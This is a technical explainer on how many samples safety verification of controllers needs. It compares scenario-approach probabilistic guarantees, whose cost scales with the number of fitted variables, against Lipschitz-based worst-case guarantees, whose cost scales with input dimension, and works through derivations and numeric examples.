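# How many samples safety verification needs: dependence on dimension and on the Lipschitz constant

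## What a sample-based safety guarantee says and what its cost can depend on

Sample-based safety verification, used in control engineering and machine learning, uses a finite number of tests to establish that a system is safe on inputs that nobody has tested. Engineers turn to it when they can run or simulate a system but cannot analyze its equations, either because they do not know them or because the equations include a component, such as a neural network, that is too complicated for exact methods. A *probabilistic guarantee* means that the system is safe on all but a small fraction of inputs, while a *worst-case guarantee* means that it is safe on every input in a given set. The number of tests needed grows with different quantities for each guarantee, and the literature calls more than one of these quantities "dimension".

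### An example with three cars

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) studies three simulated cars on a plane. Each car moves at a constant speed and controls only its steering, so its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, and nine numbers describe all three cars. A neural network controller steers them. Two cars collide when the distance between them falls to 0.25. For a starting state x, let f(x) be 0.25 minus the smallest distance between any two cars during the run. Ignoring runs where that distance is exactly 0.25, a run is safe when f(x) ≤ 0, and the controller is safe when this holds for every starting state.

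One simulation gives the value of f at one starting state, and there are infinitely many starting states. The traditional approach is to solve the underlying equations on a grid. For a single car, whose state has three coordinates, Lin and Bansal's reference solution used 101 grid points per coordinate, or about a million in all. The same spacing in nine coordinates would take about 10¹⁸ points. Lin and Bansal put the practical limit of grid methods at around five coordinates.

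Their own method draws starting states at random from the region that the network rates as safe and runs the controller from each. If any run ends in a collision, the method raises the rating a state needs to count as safe and draws a fresh batch. It stops when a whole batch passes. The batch size was 75,683 for the three cars, for a single car with three coordinates, and for a landing rocket with six, because its formula does not contain the number of coordinates.

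### Coordinates of the input and numbers that the tester fits

The *input dimension*, n, is the number of coordinates of the space from which the tester draws inputs. For the three cars, n = 9. The *decision variables* are the numbers that the tester fits to the samples, and d is the number of decision variables. In the car example, d = 1 because the tester fits only the threshold. The network's weights do not count toward d because training fixed them before the sampling began.

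Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give an example where d is larger than n. They design a compensator that cancels a measured disturbance in a system with four uncertain coefficients. All four depend on two underlying numbers, which they draw from a square, so n = 2. They fit two compensator coefficients and an upper bound on the variance of the output, so d = 3. They calculate that they need 5,206 *scenarios*, which are independently drawn samples of the uncertain input. Each scenario imposes one constraint on the fitted numbers.

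The phrase "high dimension" in a title does not specify which quantity is large. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) is about large d, and in its own comparison its sample count improves on the standard one from d = 573 upward. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) uses "curse of dimensionality" for growth in the dimension of the uncertain input, which is n in the notation above, but the paper itself uses n for the number of decision variables.

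The two quantities can also be linked in practice. Suppose a verifier fits a quadratic function of the state as a safety certificate. The function has 10 coefficients in three coordinates and 55 in nine. The standard scenario count is linear in d and has no term in n, but this verifier still needs more samples in higher dimensions because the extra coordinates add coefficients, which increase d. The increase is modest compared with the number of samples a grid would need.

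### The tolerated fraction and the luck of the draw

Probabilistic guarantees rest on *independent sampling*, which means that the tester draws every input from the same distribution and no draw influences another, as with repeated rolls of a die. Successive states from a single run are not independent, because each state affects the next. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the scenario approach therefore typically needs a separate run for each sample, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical on a physical machine.

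The *violation probability*, ε, is the probability that a new input, drawn from the same distribution as the samples, breaks the constraint that held on all of them. Lin and Bansal set its limit at 10⁻³, or one starting state in a thousand. As Campi and colleagues explain, the sampling distribution sometimes describes how often situations occur and sometimes only how much importance the designer attaches to them. If a tester samples starting states uniformly but the cars in service mostly start close together, the failure rate in service can be very different from the rate in testing.

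The samples are themselves random, and a tester can be unlucky. In the extreme case all N draws land on the same input, and the tester learns almost nothing about the others. The *confidence parameter*, β, is the probability that the samples were so unrepresentative that the stated limit on ε fails. The complete guarantee thus has one probability inside another:

Pr over the N samples [ Pr over a fresh x ( f(x) > 0 ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − β.

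Making β very small adds relatively few samples. Campi and colleagues need 5,206 scenarios for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, and their formula gives 9,811 for β = 10⁻²⁰. Setting β = 0 would require infinitely many. Lin and Bansal chose β = 10⁻¹⁶, which is negligible in practice. Their choice of ε matters much more, since halving ε doubles the number of runs.

### How a system that fails one time in a million passes

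Suppose the possible starting states form a cube with sides of length 1, and the tester draws from it uniformly. The controller works everywhere except in a box in one corner that fills one millionth of the cube. With a probability of about 93 percent, 75,683 independent runs all miss the box. If they do, the tester reports that at most one start in a thousand is unsafe. The report is correct, since the true fraction is a thousand times smaller, but the controller still fails every time it starts in the box.

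Even when the probability of failure is small, the box can extend far along every coordinate, increasingly so as n grows. This is because volume in n dimensions scales as the nth power of length, a fact that Vershynin (2025) uses in *High-Dimensional Probability* to bound the volume of many-sided bodies. In three dimensions, a box with one millionth of the unit cube's volume has sides of 0.01. In nine dimensions, its sides are about 0.215, so the failing region covers more than a fifth of the range of every coordinate.

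Lin and Bansal's results contain failures of this sort. After each controller passed, they drew a million new starting states from the region where it had passed. About five in a million were unsafe for both the three-car problem and the rocket, and 3 and 32 in a million were unsafe for two versions of the single-car problem. All these rates are far below the permitted thousand per million, but none is zero. A fleet making a million such starts a day would average several failures daily.

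A probabilistic guarantee can hold even when the tester has seen failures. The later paper *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) counts the unsafe runs in a batch and loosens the limit on ε accordingly. For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 percent increased the verified volume from 0.56 to 0.81. That may well be a sensible trade, but it shows that the guarantee limits the rate of failures.

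Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, raise the same concern about estimates of the reachable set, the set of states a system can reach. An estimate can satisfy a limit on the missed probability and still leave out a thin region far from the rest, and that region may contain the dangerous states.

Fitting adds a further difficulty, because an optimizer pushes its solution up against the sampled constraints. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give an example with one decision variable and one uncertain number, where the task is in essence to find the largest x that does not exceed any number between 0 and 1. The worst-case answer is 0. An optimizer given only N random numbers from the interval returns the smallest of them, which is positive with probability 1, so it violates the worst-case constraint however large N is. Under uniform sampling,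 the violation probability averages 1/(N + 1), which shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero.

### What links tested inputs to untested ones

A worst-case guarantee from finitely many tests needs some prior fact that ties the value of f at an untested input to its value at a tested one. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes such guarantees as generally infeasible for a black-box system without knowledge of this kind. The usual fact is a limit on how fast f can change. The *Lipschitz constant*, L, is the most by which f can change per unit of distance moved in its input:

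|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

With L = 2, a move of 0.05 changes f by at most 0.1. The *margin*, m, is the amount by which a tested input satisfies the safety constraint. If the closest the cars came in some run was 0.35, then f = −0.1 there and m = 0.1. Every starting state within m/L = 0.05 of the tested one is therefore safe, even if it is never tested.

This reasoning requires a *certified Lipschitz bound*, meaning a proved upper bound on L. An estimate from data may be too low. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes a simple procedure that samples many pairs of points and takes the steepest slope between them, and it describes the result as a lower bound on L. If the true L were 4, the safe distance in the example would be 0.025, and a tester who relied on an estimate of 2 would certify states that might fail.

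To cover every input, the certified neighborhoods must together fill the input set. The *covering number* is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain a set. With a radius of 0.05, it is 10 for a segment of length 1. For a square with sides of length 1, it is 100 if distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences, which makes the balls small squares. In n dimensions it is 10ⁿ, so the number of samples needed for this kind of worst-case guarantee grows exponentially with dimension.

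### The choice of norm

Both L and the covering number depend on the norm, the rule used to measure the length of a vector. The largest-coordinate norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, while the Euclidean norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Opposite corners of the unit cube differ by 1 in every coordinate, so their distance in the largest-coordinate norm is 1 for every n. Their Euclidean distance is √n, which is 3 when n = 9 and 100 when n = 10,000.

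A Lipschitz constant from one norm is therefore unsafe to use with distances in the other. For example, the function f(x) = (x₁ + … + x₉)/3 − c, where c is a constant, has L = 1 in the Euclidean norm. In the largest-coordinate norm it has L = 3, because raising all nine coordinates by 0.1 raises f by 0.3. Suppose the margin at a tested point is 0.1. Combining L = 1 with largest-coordinate distances would certify a box that extends 0.1 in every coordinate direction, but f rises by 0.3 at one corner of that box, three times the margin. The correct box extends only 0.033. In general, the largest-coordinate constant lies between the Euclidean constant and √n times it.

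The number of balls also depends on the norm. The lecture notes *Random Process and Metric Entropy* (Chen and Wang, 2022) compare the cube of half-width 1 with the Euclidean ball of radius 1 inside it. Covering the cube with small Euclidean balls takes more of them than covering the ball does, by a factor of (√n)ⁿ, up to a constant raised to the nth power. For n = 9, (√n)ⁿ is 19,683. In applications, units must also be chosen before any norm has a meaning, since a car's position is a length and its heading is an angle.

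### Assumptions and costs side by side

The scenario approach requires little knowledge of the system. According to *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), its bound holds for any distribution, and the uncertainty need not be Gaussian or even bounded. The standard form that Campi and colleagues present does require convexity in the decision variables, meaning that if two choices of the fitted numbers satisfy a constraint, every weighted average of them does too.

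A tester using a Lipschitz method can sample on a grid or at random. With a grid, the conclusion for a deterministic system involves no probability. Samari and colleagues explain that with independent random samples, the Lipschitz bound removes ε from the guarantee but β remains, because an unlucky draw can leave part of the input set unvisited. Random sampling also needs a distribution that gives every small ball some minimum probability. In both cases, the tester learns only after the tests whether the margin was large enough for the conclusion to hold.

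| Guarantee | What it assumes | What the sample count depends on | What does not enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic, by the scenario approach | Independent samples; constraints convex in the decision variables | ε, β, d | n, L, m |
| Worst-case, from a grid | Certified Lipschitz bound; free choice of test inputs; sufficient margin at every test | n, L, m, the norm, the size of the input set | ε, β |
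| Worst-case with confidence 1 − β, from random samples | Certified Lipschitz bound; independent samples that can reach every region; constraints convex in the decision variables; sufficient margin | n, L, m, β, d, the norm, the input set and its sampling distribution | ε |

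## How the scenario approach bounds the violation probability

### One fitted number

The simplest scenario problem has d = 1. A tester draws N inputs independently, computes f at each, and reports the largest value, θ. This solves an optimization problem, since θ is the smallest number that satisfies the constraint f(xᵢ) ≤ θ for every sample. A new input violates the constraint if its value of f is above θ, and the tester wants the probability of a violation to be at most ε. If it is, and θ ≤ 0, then at most a fraction ε of inputs is unsafe.

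Suppose, to keep things simple, that f takes no single value with positive probability. Then there is a level t that exactly a fraction ε of inputs exceed. The violation probability is above ε only if θ lies below t, and for that to happen all N samples must miss the inputs that exceed t. Each sample misses them with probability 1 − ε, and the samples are independent, so

Pr(violation probability > ε) = (1 − ε)^N.

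Setting (1 − ε)ᴺ equal to β gives N = ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the tester needs 1,375 samples. This number does not depend on the input's dimension, because the argument uses only the probability that f exceeds a certain level.

### Several fitted numbers and the scenarios that determine them

A designer who fits more than one number, such as the coefficients of a certificate, solves a *scenario program*. Let θ now stand for a list of d decision variables. The designer draws N inputs and solves

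minimize c·θ over θ in Θ, subject to g(θ, xᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here c is a fixed list of costs, Θ is a fixed convex set of permitted designs, and g(θ, x) ≤ 0 is the requirement that input x imposes on the design. For each x, g must be convex in θ, but it can depend on x in any way. The cost is linear, but a designer can handle a convex cost by minimizing an extra decision variable that bounds it from above. Campi and colleagues did this in their compensator example, where the third decision variable was an upper bound on the output variance.

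Most of the N constraints do not affect the solution. A *support constraint* is one whose removal would change the solution, and *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) proved that a convex program has at most d of them.

The case d = 2 shows why. If three scenarios were support constraints, removing any one of them would allow a design that has a lower objective value than the optimum and satisfies every constraint except the removed one. We can move each of these three designs in a straight line toward the optimum until all three have the same objective value, still slightly below the optimal value. By convexity, each still satisfies every constraint other than its own. When d = 2, designs with equal objective values lie on a line, so one of the three lies between the other two. The other two both satisfy the one constraint it might violate, so by convexity it satisfies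 that constraint too. It would then satisfy every constraint with an objective value below the optimum, which is impossible. For larger d, Calafiore and Campi repeat a similar step, lowering the dimension by one each time, until three points on a line remain.

### The average violation

The limit on support constraints also limits the average violation probability. Suppose we draw N + 1 scenarios, set one aside, and solve the program with the other N. If the solution violates the scenario set aside, putting that scenario back would change the solution, so it is a support constraint of the full program. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios can be violated in this way when set aside. Since all the scenarios come from the same distribution, any one can serve as the fresh input, so the probability that a fresh input violates a solution based on N samples is at most d/(N + 1).

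That is an average over all possible draws, but a tester wants a statement that holds with confidence 1 − β. To get one, Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε. This gives N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1. The bound already has no term for the input dimension, and they contrasted this with a grid, which grows exponentially with that dimension. However, halving β doubles the number of samples.

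One test of the method used a linear program with two decision variables and eight uncertain numbers, so d = 2 and n = 8. With ε = β = 0.01, the formula gives 19,999 samples. The program's special form also allowed an exact solution that holds for every possible input, with an objective value of −1.5590. The scenario solution's value was slightly lower, at −1.5594, because it did not have to satisfy the constraints for every input. A grid with ten points per uncertain number would have produced 100 million constraints.

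### The exact distribution of the violation

The following year, Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, gave a bound that falls exponentially with N. Write V for the violation probability of the scenario solution and C(N, d) for the number of ways to choose d items from N. The 2006 bound is

Pr(V > ε) ≤ C(N, d) · (1 − ε)^(N − d).

The bound can be read as a sum over all groups of d scenarios that might determine the solution. If a group determines a solution with V > ε, that solution satisfies the constraints of all the other N − d scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N − d). The sum over all C(N, d) groups can be far above 1, which makes the bound useless.

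Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced the sum with an exact calculation. Their theorem is

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. When d = 1, this equals (1 − ε)^N.

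The proof begins with *fully supported* problems, which have exactly d support constraints with probability 1 for every number of samples from d upward. Draw just d scenarios, solve the program, and let V be the violation probability of the solution, whose distribution is unknown for now. Then draw m − d more. The first d scenarios are the support constraints of the larger program if the solution they determine satisfies all the later ones, which for a given V happens with probability (1 − V)^(m − d). Any other group of d has the same chance of being the support group. There are C(m, d) groups, and exactly one of them is the support group, so

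C(m, d) · E[(1 − V)^(m − d)] = 1 for every m ≥ d,

where E denotes the average. These equations fix all the moments of 1 − V, meaning the averages of its powers. The moments of a quantity between 0 and 1 determine its distribution completely, and the only distribution that fits is Pr(V ≤ α) = α^d.

For N samples, Campi and Garatti use the same grouping but count only the cases where V is above ε:

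Suppose we solve a convex program with d decision variables using N independently sampled constraints, and let V be the probability that the solution violates a new sampled constraint. If the program always has a unique solution and is fully supported, meaning that with probability one exactly d of the sampled constraints would change the solution if removed, then the probability that V exceeds a tolerance ε is Pr(V > ε) = C(N, d) · ∫ (1 − α)^(N − d) · d · α^(d − 1) dα, integrated from ε to 1. For other convex programs with a unique solution, the right-hand side is an upper bound.

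Integrating by parts d − 1 times and evaluating the last integral turns this into the binomial sum. All fully supported problems with the same d and N therefore have the same distribution of V, whatever their constraints and inputs. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, identify it as a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1. This is also the distribution of the dth smallest of N uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and its mean is d/(N + 1).

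When a problem sometimes has fewer than d support constraints, the binomial sum is only an upper bound. Campi and Garatti prove this by growing a ball around the solution until it touches enough constraints to bring the total up to d, and then applying the argument above to the ball. The ball violates every constraint that the solution violates, so its violation probability is at least as large. For some problems, they also shift every constraint by a small random amount and then shrink the shifts to zero.

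They illustrate both cases with 1,650 random points in a plane. The first task is to find the strip of smallest vertical width that contains all the points, using three decision variables for its slope, height and half-width. This problem is fully supported, and the probability that the strip misses more than 1 percent of the distribution is almost exactly 10⁻⁵. The 2006 bound on the same probability is 48.4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The second task is to find the smallest disk that contains the points. It also has three decision variables, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter can determine the disk alone, so the probability that the disk misses more than 1 percent of the distribution is lower than 10⁻⁵.

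Garatti and Campi report that problems in applications are often not fully supported, which makes the binomial bound loose. They obtain a tighter bound by counting the support constraints after solving the program.

The theorem also requires the sampled program to have a unique solution. If several designs are equally good, the designer can pick the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. A draw may produce no solution to certify, but Campi and Garatti show that the probability of finding a solution with V > ε still satisfies the same bound.

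### From the theorem to a number of samples

To use the theorem, a tester chooses ε and β and finds the smallest N for which the binomial sum is at most β. A computer does this easily, but the sum does not show how N depends on the other quantities. Campi and colleagues give a simpler count that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

A short proof of this and of a better formula appears in Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems*. Choose any number a > 1 and multiply the ith term of the binomial sum by a^(d − 1 − i). Because i is at most d − 1, no term gets smaller. Extending the sum to i = N can only increase it further, and the binomial theorem then gives the total in closed form:

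a^(d − 1) · (1 − ε + ε/a)^N.

This is at most β whenever

N ≥ (1/ε) · (a/(a − 1)) · (ln(1/β) + (d − 1) · ln a).

With a = 2, the leading factor is 2/ε and the other factor is smaller than ln(1/β) + d, so the simple count of (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d) samples is sufficient. Alamo and colleagues set a = e, which gives N ≥ (1.59/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d − 1).

The table shows what each formula requires for d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁶.

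| Condition on N | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 | 99,999,999 | 999,999,999 | 9,999,999,999 |
| 2006: C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N − d) ≤ β | 605 | 8,934 | 115,209 |
| Simple: N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | 477 | 4,764 | 47,632 |
| 2015: N ≥ (1.59/ε)(ln(1/β) + d − 1) | 363 | 3,628 | 36,277 |
| 2008: binomial sum ≤ β | 316 | 3,260 | 32,699 |

The simple formula requires about 50% more samples than the exact condition. This hardly matters if each sample is a quick simulation, but if each is a run of a physical machine, it is better to solve the exact condition. Lin and Bansal used the simple formula to set their batch size at 75,683 runs. The exact condition gives 36,823 at the same ε and β for a single threshold fitted to a single batch.

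For large d, Alamo and colleagues have a formula that does better than the one with 1.59:

N ≥ (1/ε) · (d − 1 + ln(1/β) + √(2(d − 1) · ln(1/β))).

For d = 1,000 decision variables, a violation probability of at most ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of at most β = 10⁻⁶, the formula N ≥ [d − 1 + ln(1/β) + √(2(d − 1) ln(1/β))]/ε gives 117,896 samples. The formula N ≥ 1.59[d − 1 + ln(1/β)]/ε gives 161,038, and the simpler N ≥ 2[d + ln(1/β)]/ε gives 202,764.

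### What each parameter costs

The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε, and almost exactly proportional when ε is small. In the bottom row of the table, each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the number by slightly more than ten. A tester who wants a failure rate below one in a million needs several million samples even when d is small.

The required number of samples grows logarithmically in 1/β. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, reducing β from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ raises the exact count from 2,942 (listed by Campi and Garatti) to only 3,260.

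In the simple formula, each additional decision variable adds 2/ε samples. For a quadratic certificate, going from three state coordinates (d = 10) to nine (d = 55) raises this count from 4,764 to 13,764 at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. The exact count for the same ε and β is 1,375 for d = 1, 3,260 for d = 10 and about 15,500 for d = 100. Linear growth in d is unavoidable for convex programs in general, because the average violation of a fully supported problem is exactly d/(N + 1). N must therefore be at least roughly d/ε before the violation is typically below ε.

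Neither n nor L appears in the bound. Garatti and Campi emphasize that the set of possible inputs need not have coordinates or any notion of distance, so it is meaningless to ask whether the samples "fill up" this set. In an example from *The scenario approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021), each scenario is a patient who receives a medical therapy, and the fitted object is an interval that predicts how well the therapy works. The method doesn't require a measure of distance between patients. A Lipschitz constant can't be defined without a distance, so the theorem could not depend on one.

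The drawback of this generality is that the theorem limits how often a constraint fails but not how badly. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1. The single decision variable θ must be at least a million when x is at most 10⁻⁶ and at least zero otherwise, and the designer wants the smallest possible θ. The probability that 1,375 samples include no x that small is about 99.9 percent, and in that case the scenario solution is θ = 0. This solution meets the guarantee of at most 1 percent violations, but when x is at most 10⁻⁶, it falls short by a million.

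### The connection to learning theory

In machine learning, a guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − β ("probably"), a rule learned from examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new ones ("approximately"). The scenario theorem is a PAC guarantee, with scenarios as the examples and the fitted design as the rule. In their survey, Samari and colleagues therefore group scenario and PAC methods together, separately from methods based on Lipschitz continuity. In both scenario and PAC theory, a guarantee can come from the same data that produced the design. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, consider this the distinctive feature of the scenario approach, since a designer with little data does not have to hold some back for testing.

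The most basic PAC argument applies to K candidate designs fixed before sampling. A candidate with a violation probability above ε passes N tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, so the chance that any such candidate passes is at most K(1 − ε)^N. Keeping this bound at or below β = 10⁻⁶ with ε = 0.01 requires 2,292 samples for K = 10,000, compared with 1,375 for a single candidate.

A continuous design variable gives an infinite list of candidates, so K has to be replaced by something finite. Learning theorists often use the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which is the largest number of examples that the candidates can divide into passes and failures in every possible way. Calafiore and Campi avoid it, arguing that it is generally difficult to bound for a new class of problems and infinite for some convex problems, where VC theory gives no result. The number of support constraints,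 by contrast, is at most d for any convex program, and d is known from the start.

The scenario theorem applies only to the optimal design, while a VC bound applies to every design that passes all the tests, as Alamo and colleagues also note. Other designs that pass can be much worse than the optimal one. Suppose there are 10,000 points on a circle. Each scenario keeps or discards each point by the toss of a fair coin and requires the design, a location in the plane, to lie in the polygon whose corners are the points kept. After ten scenarios, about ten points will have been kept every time. Each of these points is a design that satisfies all the samples but will violate half of all future scenarios. The solution that minimizes an objective fixed in advance violates at most 2/11 of them on average. An engineer who computes a scenario solution and then adjusts it by hand can therefore lose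 the guarantee, even if the adjusted design still satisfies every sample.

### When the assumptions fail

If the samples are not independent, N overstates the amount of evidence. Suppose a tester records 1,375 states from 11 runs of 125 steps each, and the state barely changes during a run. The tester effectively has 11 samples. The chance that all of them miss a set of bad inputs with probability 0.01 is 0.99¹¹, or about 90 percent. The formula, which assumes 1,375 independent samples, gives about one in a million.

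The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment. The tester does not need to know this distribution and can use recorded observations instead of a simulator. If no set of inputs is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in testing, the bound on the violation probability rises from ε to at most 10ε, and about ten times as many samples would bring it back to ε. The theorem gives no bound for inputs that occur in deployment but could never have occurred in testing, and the system might fail on all of them.

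Convexity keeps the number of support constraints to at most d. Suppose an engineer has a numbered list of 10,000 controllers, each of which fails in half of all situations, independently of the others. The engineer tests all of them in the same ten situations and chooses the lowest-numbered controller that never failed. The engineer is choosing only one number, so d = 1, and if the theorem applied, the probability that V > 0.4 would be at most 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. But V is 0.5 for every controller on the list. On average, about five of the ten tests are support constraints, because leaving one out would often lead the engineer to choose a lower-numbered controller. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extend the scenario approach to nonconvex decisions like this one, where d no longer limits how many scenarios the choice depends on.

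## Reducing the number of fitted parameters that count

A neural network can have a million weights. If a designer fits all of them to the samples, d = 1,000,000, and for ε = 0.01 the simple scenario formula requires about 2 × 10⁸ samples. The exact condition still requires roughly d/ε, or 10⁸. Even with that many samples, the scenario theorem would not give a guarantee, because it assumes constraints that are convex in the decision variables, and a network's output is generally not convex in its weights.

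Testers have several ways to keep the required number of samples from growing with the number of fitted parameters. They can count how many samples the finished design depends on, test a finished network on fresh samples, or require a margin and limit the size of the parameters instead of their number.

### Reading the risk from the solution

A convex program has at most d support constraints, and often far fewer. Garatti and Campi show that the number k found after solving the program is a good predictor of the violation probability V. If we replace d with k in the limit of d/(N + 1) on the average violation, a solution with 100 support constraints among 1,000 scenarios should have a V of around 10 percent, whatever d is.

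Their theorem turns this estimate into an interval. For each k, take the equation

C(N, k) · t^(N − k) = (β/2N) · Σ C(i, k) · t^(i − k) + (β/6N) · Σ C(i, k) · t^(i − k),

where the first sum runs from i = k to N − 1 and the second from i = N + 1 to 4N. It has exactly two solutions that are not negative, t₁ ≤ t₂. With probability at least 1 − β, V lies between 1 − t₂ (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − t₁. For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the interval runs from 0 to 3.9 percent when k = 10, and from 5.4 to 16.3 percent when k = 100. A designer who knows only that d = 400 gets an upper limit of about 47 percent from the same 1,000 scenarios.

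Garatti and Campi tested this on 1,000 random points with 400 coordinates each. The task is to find, for each coordinate, the smallest upper limit that no point exceeds, so d = 400. A single point can set the limit for several coordinates, which brings k below 400. They solved the problem 100,000 times for each of two distributions of the points. The distribution of V differed greatly between the two, but in both cases the pairs of k and V were concentrated in the region that the theorem predicts.

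The theorem requires the program to be *non-degenerate*, which means that solving it with only the support constraints gives the same solution as solving it with all the constraints. To find k, the designer removes constraints one at a time and solves again. Only constraints that hold with equality at the solution need checking, since removing any other constraint from a convex program does not change the solution.

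Campi, Garatti and Ramponi's 2018 theory drops convexity. It covers any fixed procedure that turns samples into a decision satisfying all of them. Suppose the procedure would return the same decision if it received only k of the N samples. Call those k samples a support set. The bound then takes three steps:

1. Fix one group of k samples and the decision that the procedure makes from them alone. If this decision has V > ε(k), it satisfies the other N − k samples with probability at most (1 − ε(k))^(N − k).
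2. There are C(N, k) groups of size k, so the probability that any of them produces such a decision is at most C(N, k) · (1 − ε(k))^(N − k).
3. Since k is unknown before the samples arrive, divide β equally among the N values from 0 to N − 1, and set the expression in step 2 equal to β/N.

Solving for ε(k) gives

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N · C(N, k)))^(1/(N − k)).

With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 7.3 percent for k = 10 and 31.7 percent for k = 100, about twice the upper limits above. Garatti and Campi show that their tighter interval also holds for nonconvex decisions if the problem is non-degenerate and the decision changes when and only when a new sample violates it.

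Nonconvex problems can easily be degenerate. An example is the engineer who tests 10,000 controllers in ten situations and picks the lowest-numbered one that never failed. If controller 3 failed two of the tests, removing both would make it eligible again, but removing either one alone would not, so possibly neither test counts as a support constraint. The 2018 formula still applies, because a support set must contain enough tests to rule out every earlier controller. For a support set of five tests and β = 0.01, the formula's upper limit on V is 92 percent. The true V is 50 percent, so this limit is correct but of little use to the engineer.

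Neither result helps with ordinary neural network training. Every sample shifts the weights slightly, so leaving any one out produces a slightly different network. The support set therefore contains all N samples, so k = N and the limit on V is 1. To get a useful limit, a designer would need a training procedure whose final network depends on only a few samples.

Counting support constraints afterwards also makes it harder to plan. Lauer (2024), in *Margin-based scenario approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, points out that such bounds apply only once the solution exists, so they can't be used to decide how many samples to collect. Suppose a designer wants V ≤ 0.05 with β = 10⁻⁶ and draws 1,000 scenarios. The interval theorem certifies the solution if it has at most 16 support constraints. If it has 17, the designer needs more scenarios and must solve again, and each new attempt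 adds another chance of a false certificate. One remedy is to choose, say, ten sample sizes in advance and use β/10 at each. This requires few extra samples, because the number needed depends only logarithmically on β, but the designer may have to solve ten programs. Lauer notes that working in stages is worthwhile mainly when samples are hard to obtain and computation is easy.

### Testing a finished network with one fitted number

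A tester can keep the weights out of d altogether by finishing the training before drawing the samples, as Lin and Bansal did for the three cars. If v(x) is the network's safety rating for a starting state x, their threshold is the smallest number θ such that

v(x) ≤ θ for every start x from which the run fails.

Each failed run imposes a constraint that is linear in θ, so this is a scenario program with d = 1. For β = 10⁻¹⁶ and ε = 10⁻³, the simple formula gives their batch size:

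N = (2/10⁻³) · (ln 10¹⁶ + 1) = 2,000 × 37.84 ≈ 75,683.

In the single-car problem, the network has three hidden layers of 512 neurons, or about half a million weights. If the weights were the decision variables, the same formula would require more than a billion runs.

Lin and Bansal draw a fresh batch after every failed one, usually stopping after three or four batches, so a bad threshold has several chances to pass by luck. The probability that one passes within J batches is at most J · (1 − ε)^N. Each batch of 75,683 runs contributes only about 10⁻³³ to this bound, so the total stays far below β = 10⁻¹⁶. Under the exact condition, 38,209 runs per batch would have been enough for up to four batches.

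Freezing the network removes its size from the sample count, but its quality still determines how much the tester can certify. Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained one single-car network, using 8,000 passes instead of 100,000, and θ was 0.3728. The well-trained network had θ = −0.0016, so its own dividing line at zero was slightly too cautious. For three cars, verification removed 26 percent of the region the network had rated safe, compared with none for the well-trained single-car network. Lin and Bansal think this suggests that the learned ratings are less accurate in higher dimensions. The input dimension can therefore reduce the certified region even though it does not affect N.

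Fitting a few more thresholds can recover part of the loss. For the undertrained network, Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict where the first was wrong, sorted the starting states into ten groups by its predictions, and fitted a separate threshold in each group. This increased the verified volume by 35 percent. Each group needs its own batch of samples, and the probability that any of the ten guarantees fails is at most 10β.

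### Tolerating some failures

A single failure at a highly rated start can force θ up and remove a large region. In their later paper, Lin and Bansal keep the region and count the failures instead. If k of N runs from a region fail, they certify any ε that satisfies

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, k.

This is the binomial sum from the scenario theorem with d replaced by k + 1, so each tolerated failure has the same effect on the bound as one more decision variable. For example, with 731 failures in 3,684,118 three-car runs, the upper bound on ε at β = 10⁻¹⁶ is about 0.00026.

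The limit applies to a region the tester chose before the runs. A tester who compares 1,000 thresholds on the same runs and keeps the best one should multiply β by 1,000. If β was 10⁻¹⁶, it is still only 10⁻¹³ after this correction.

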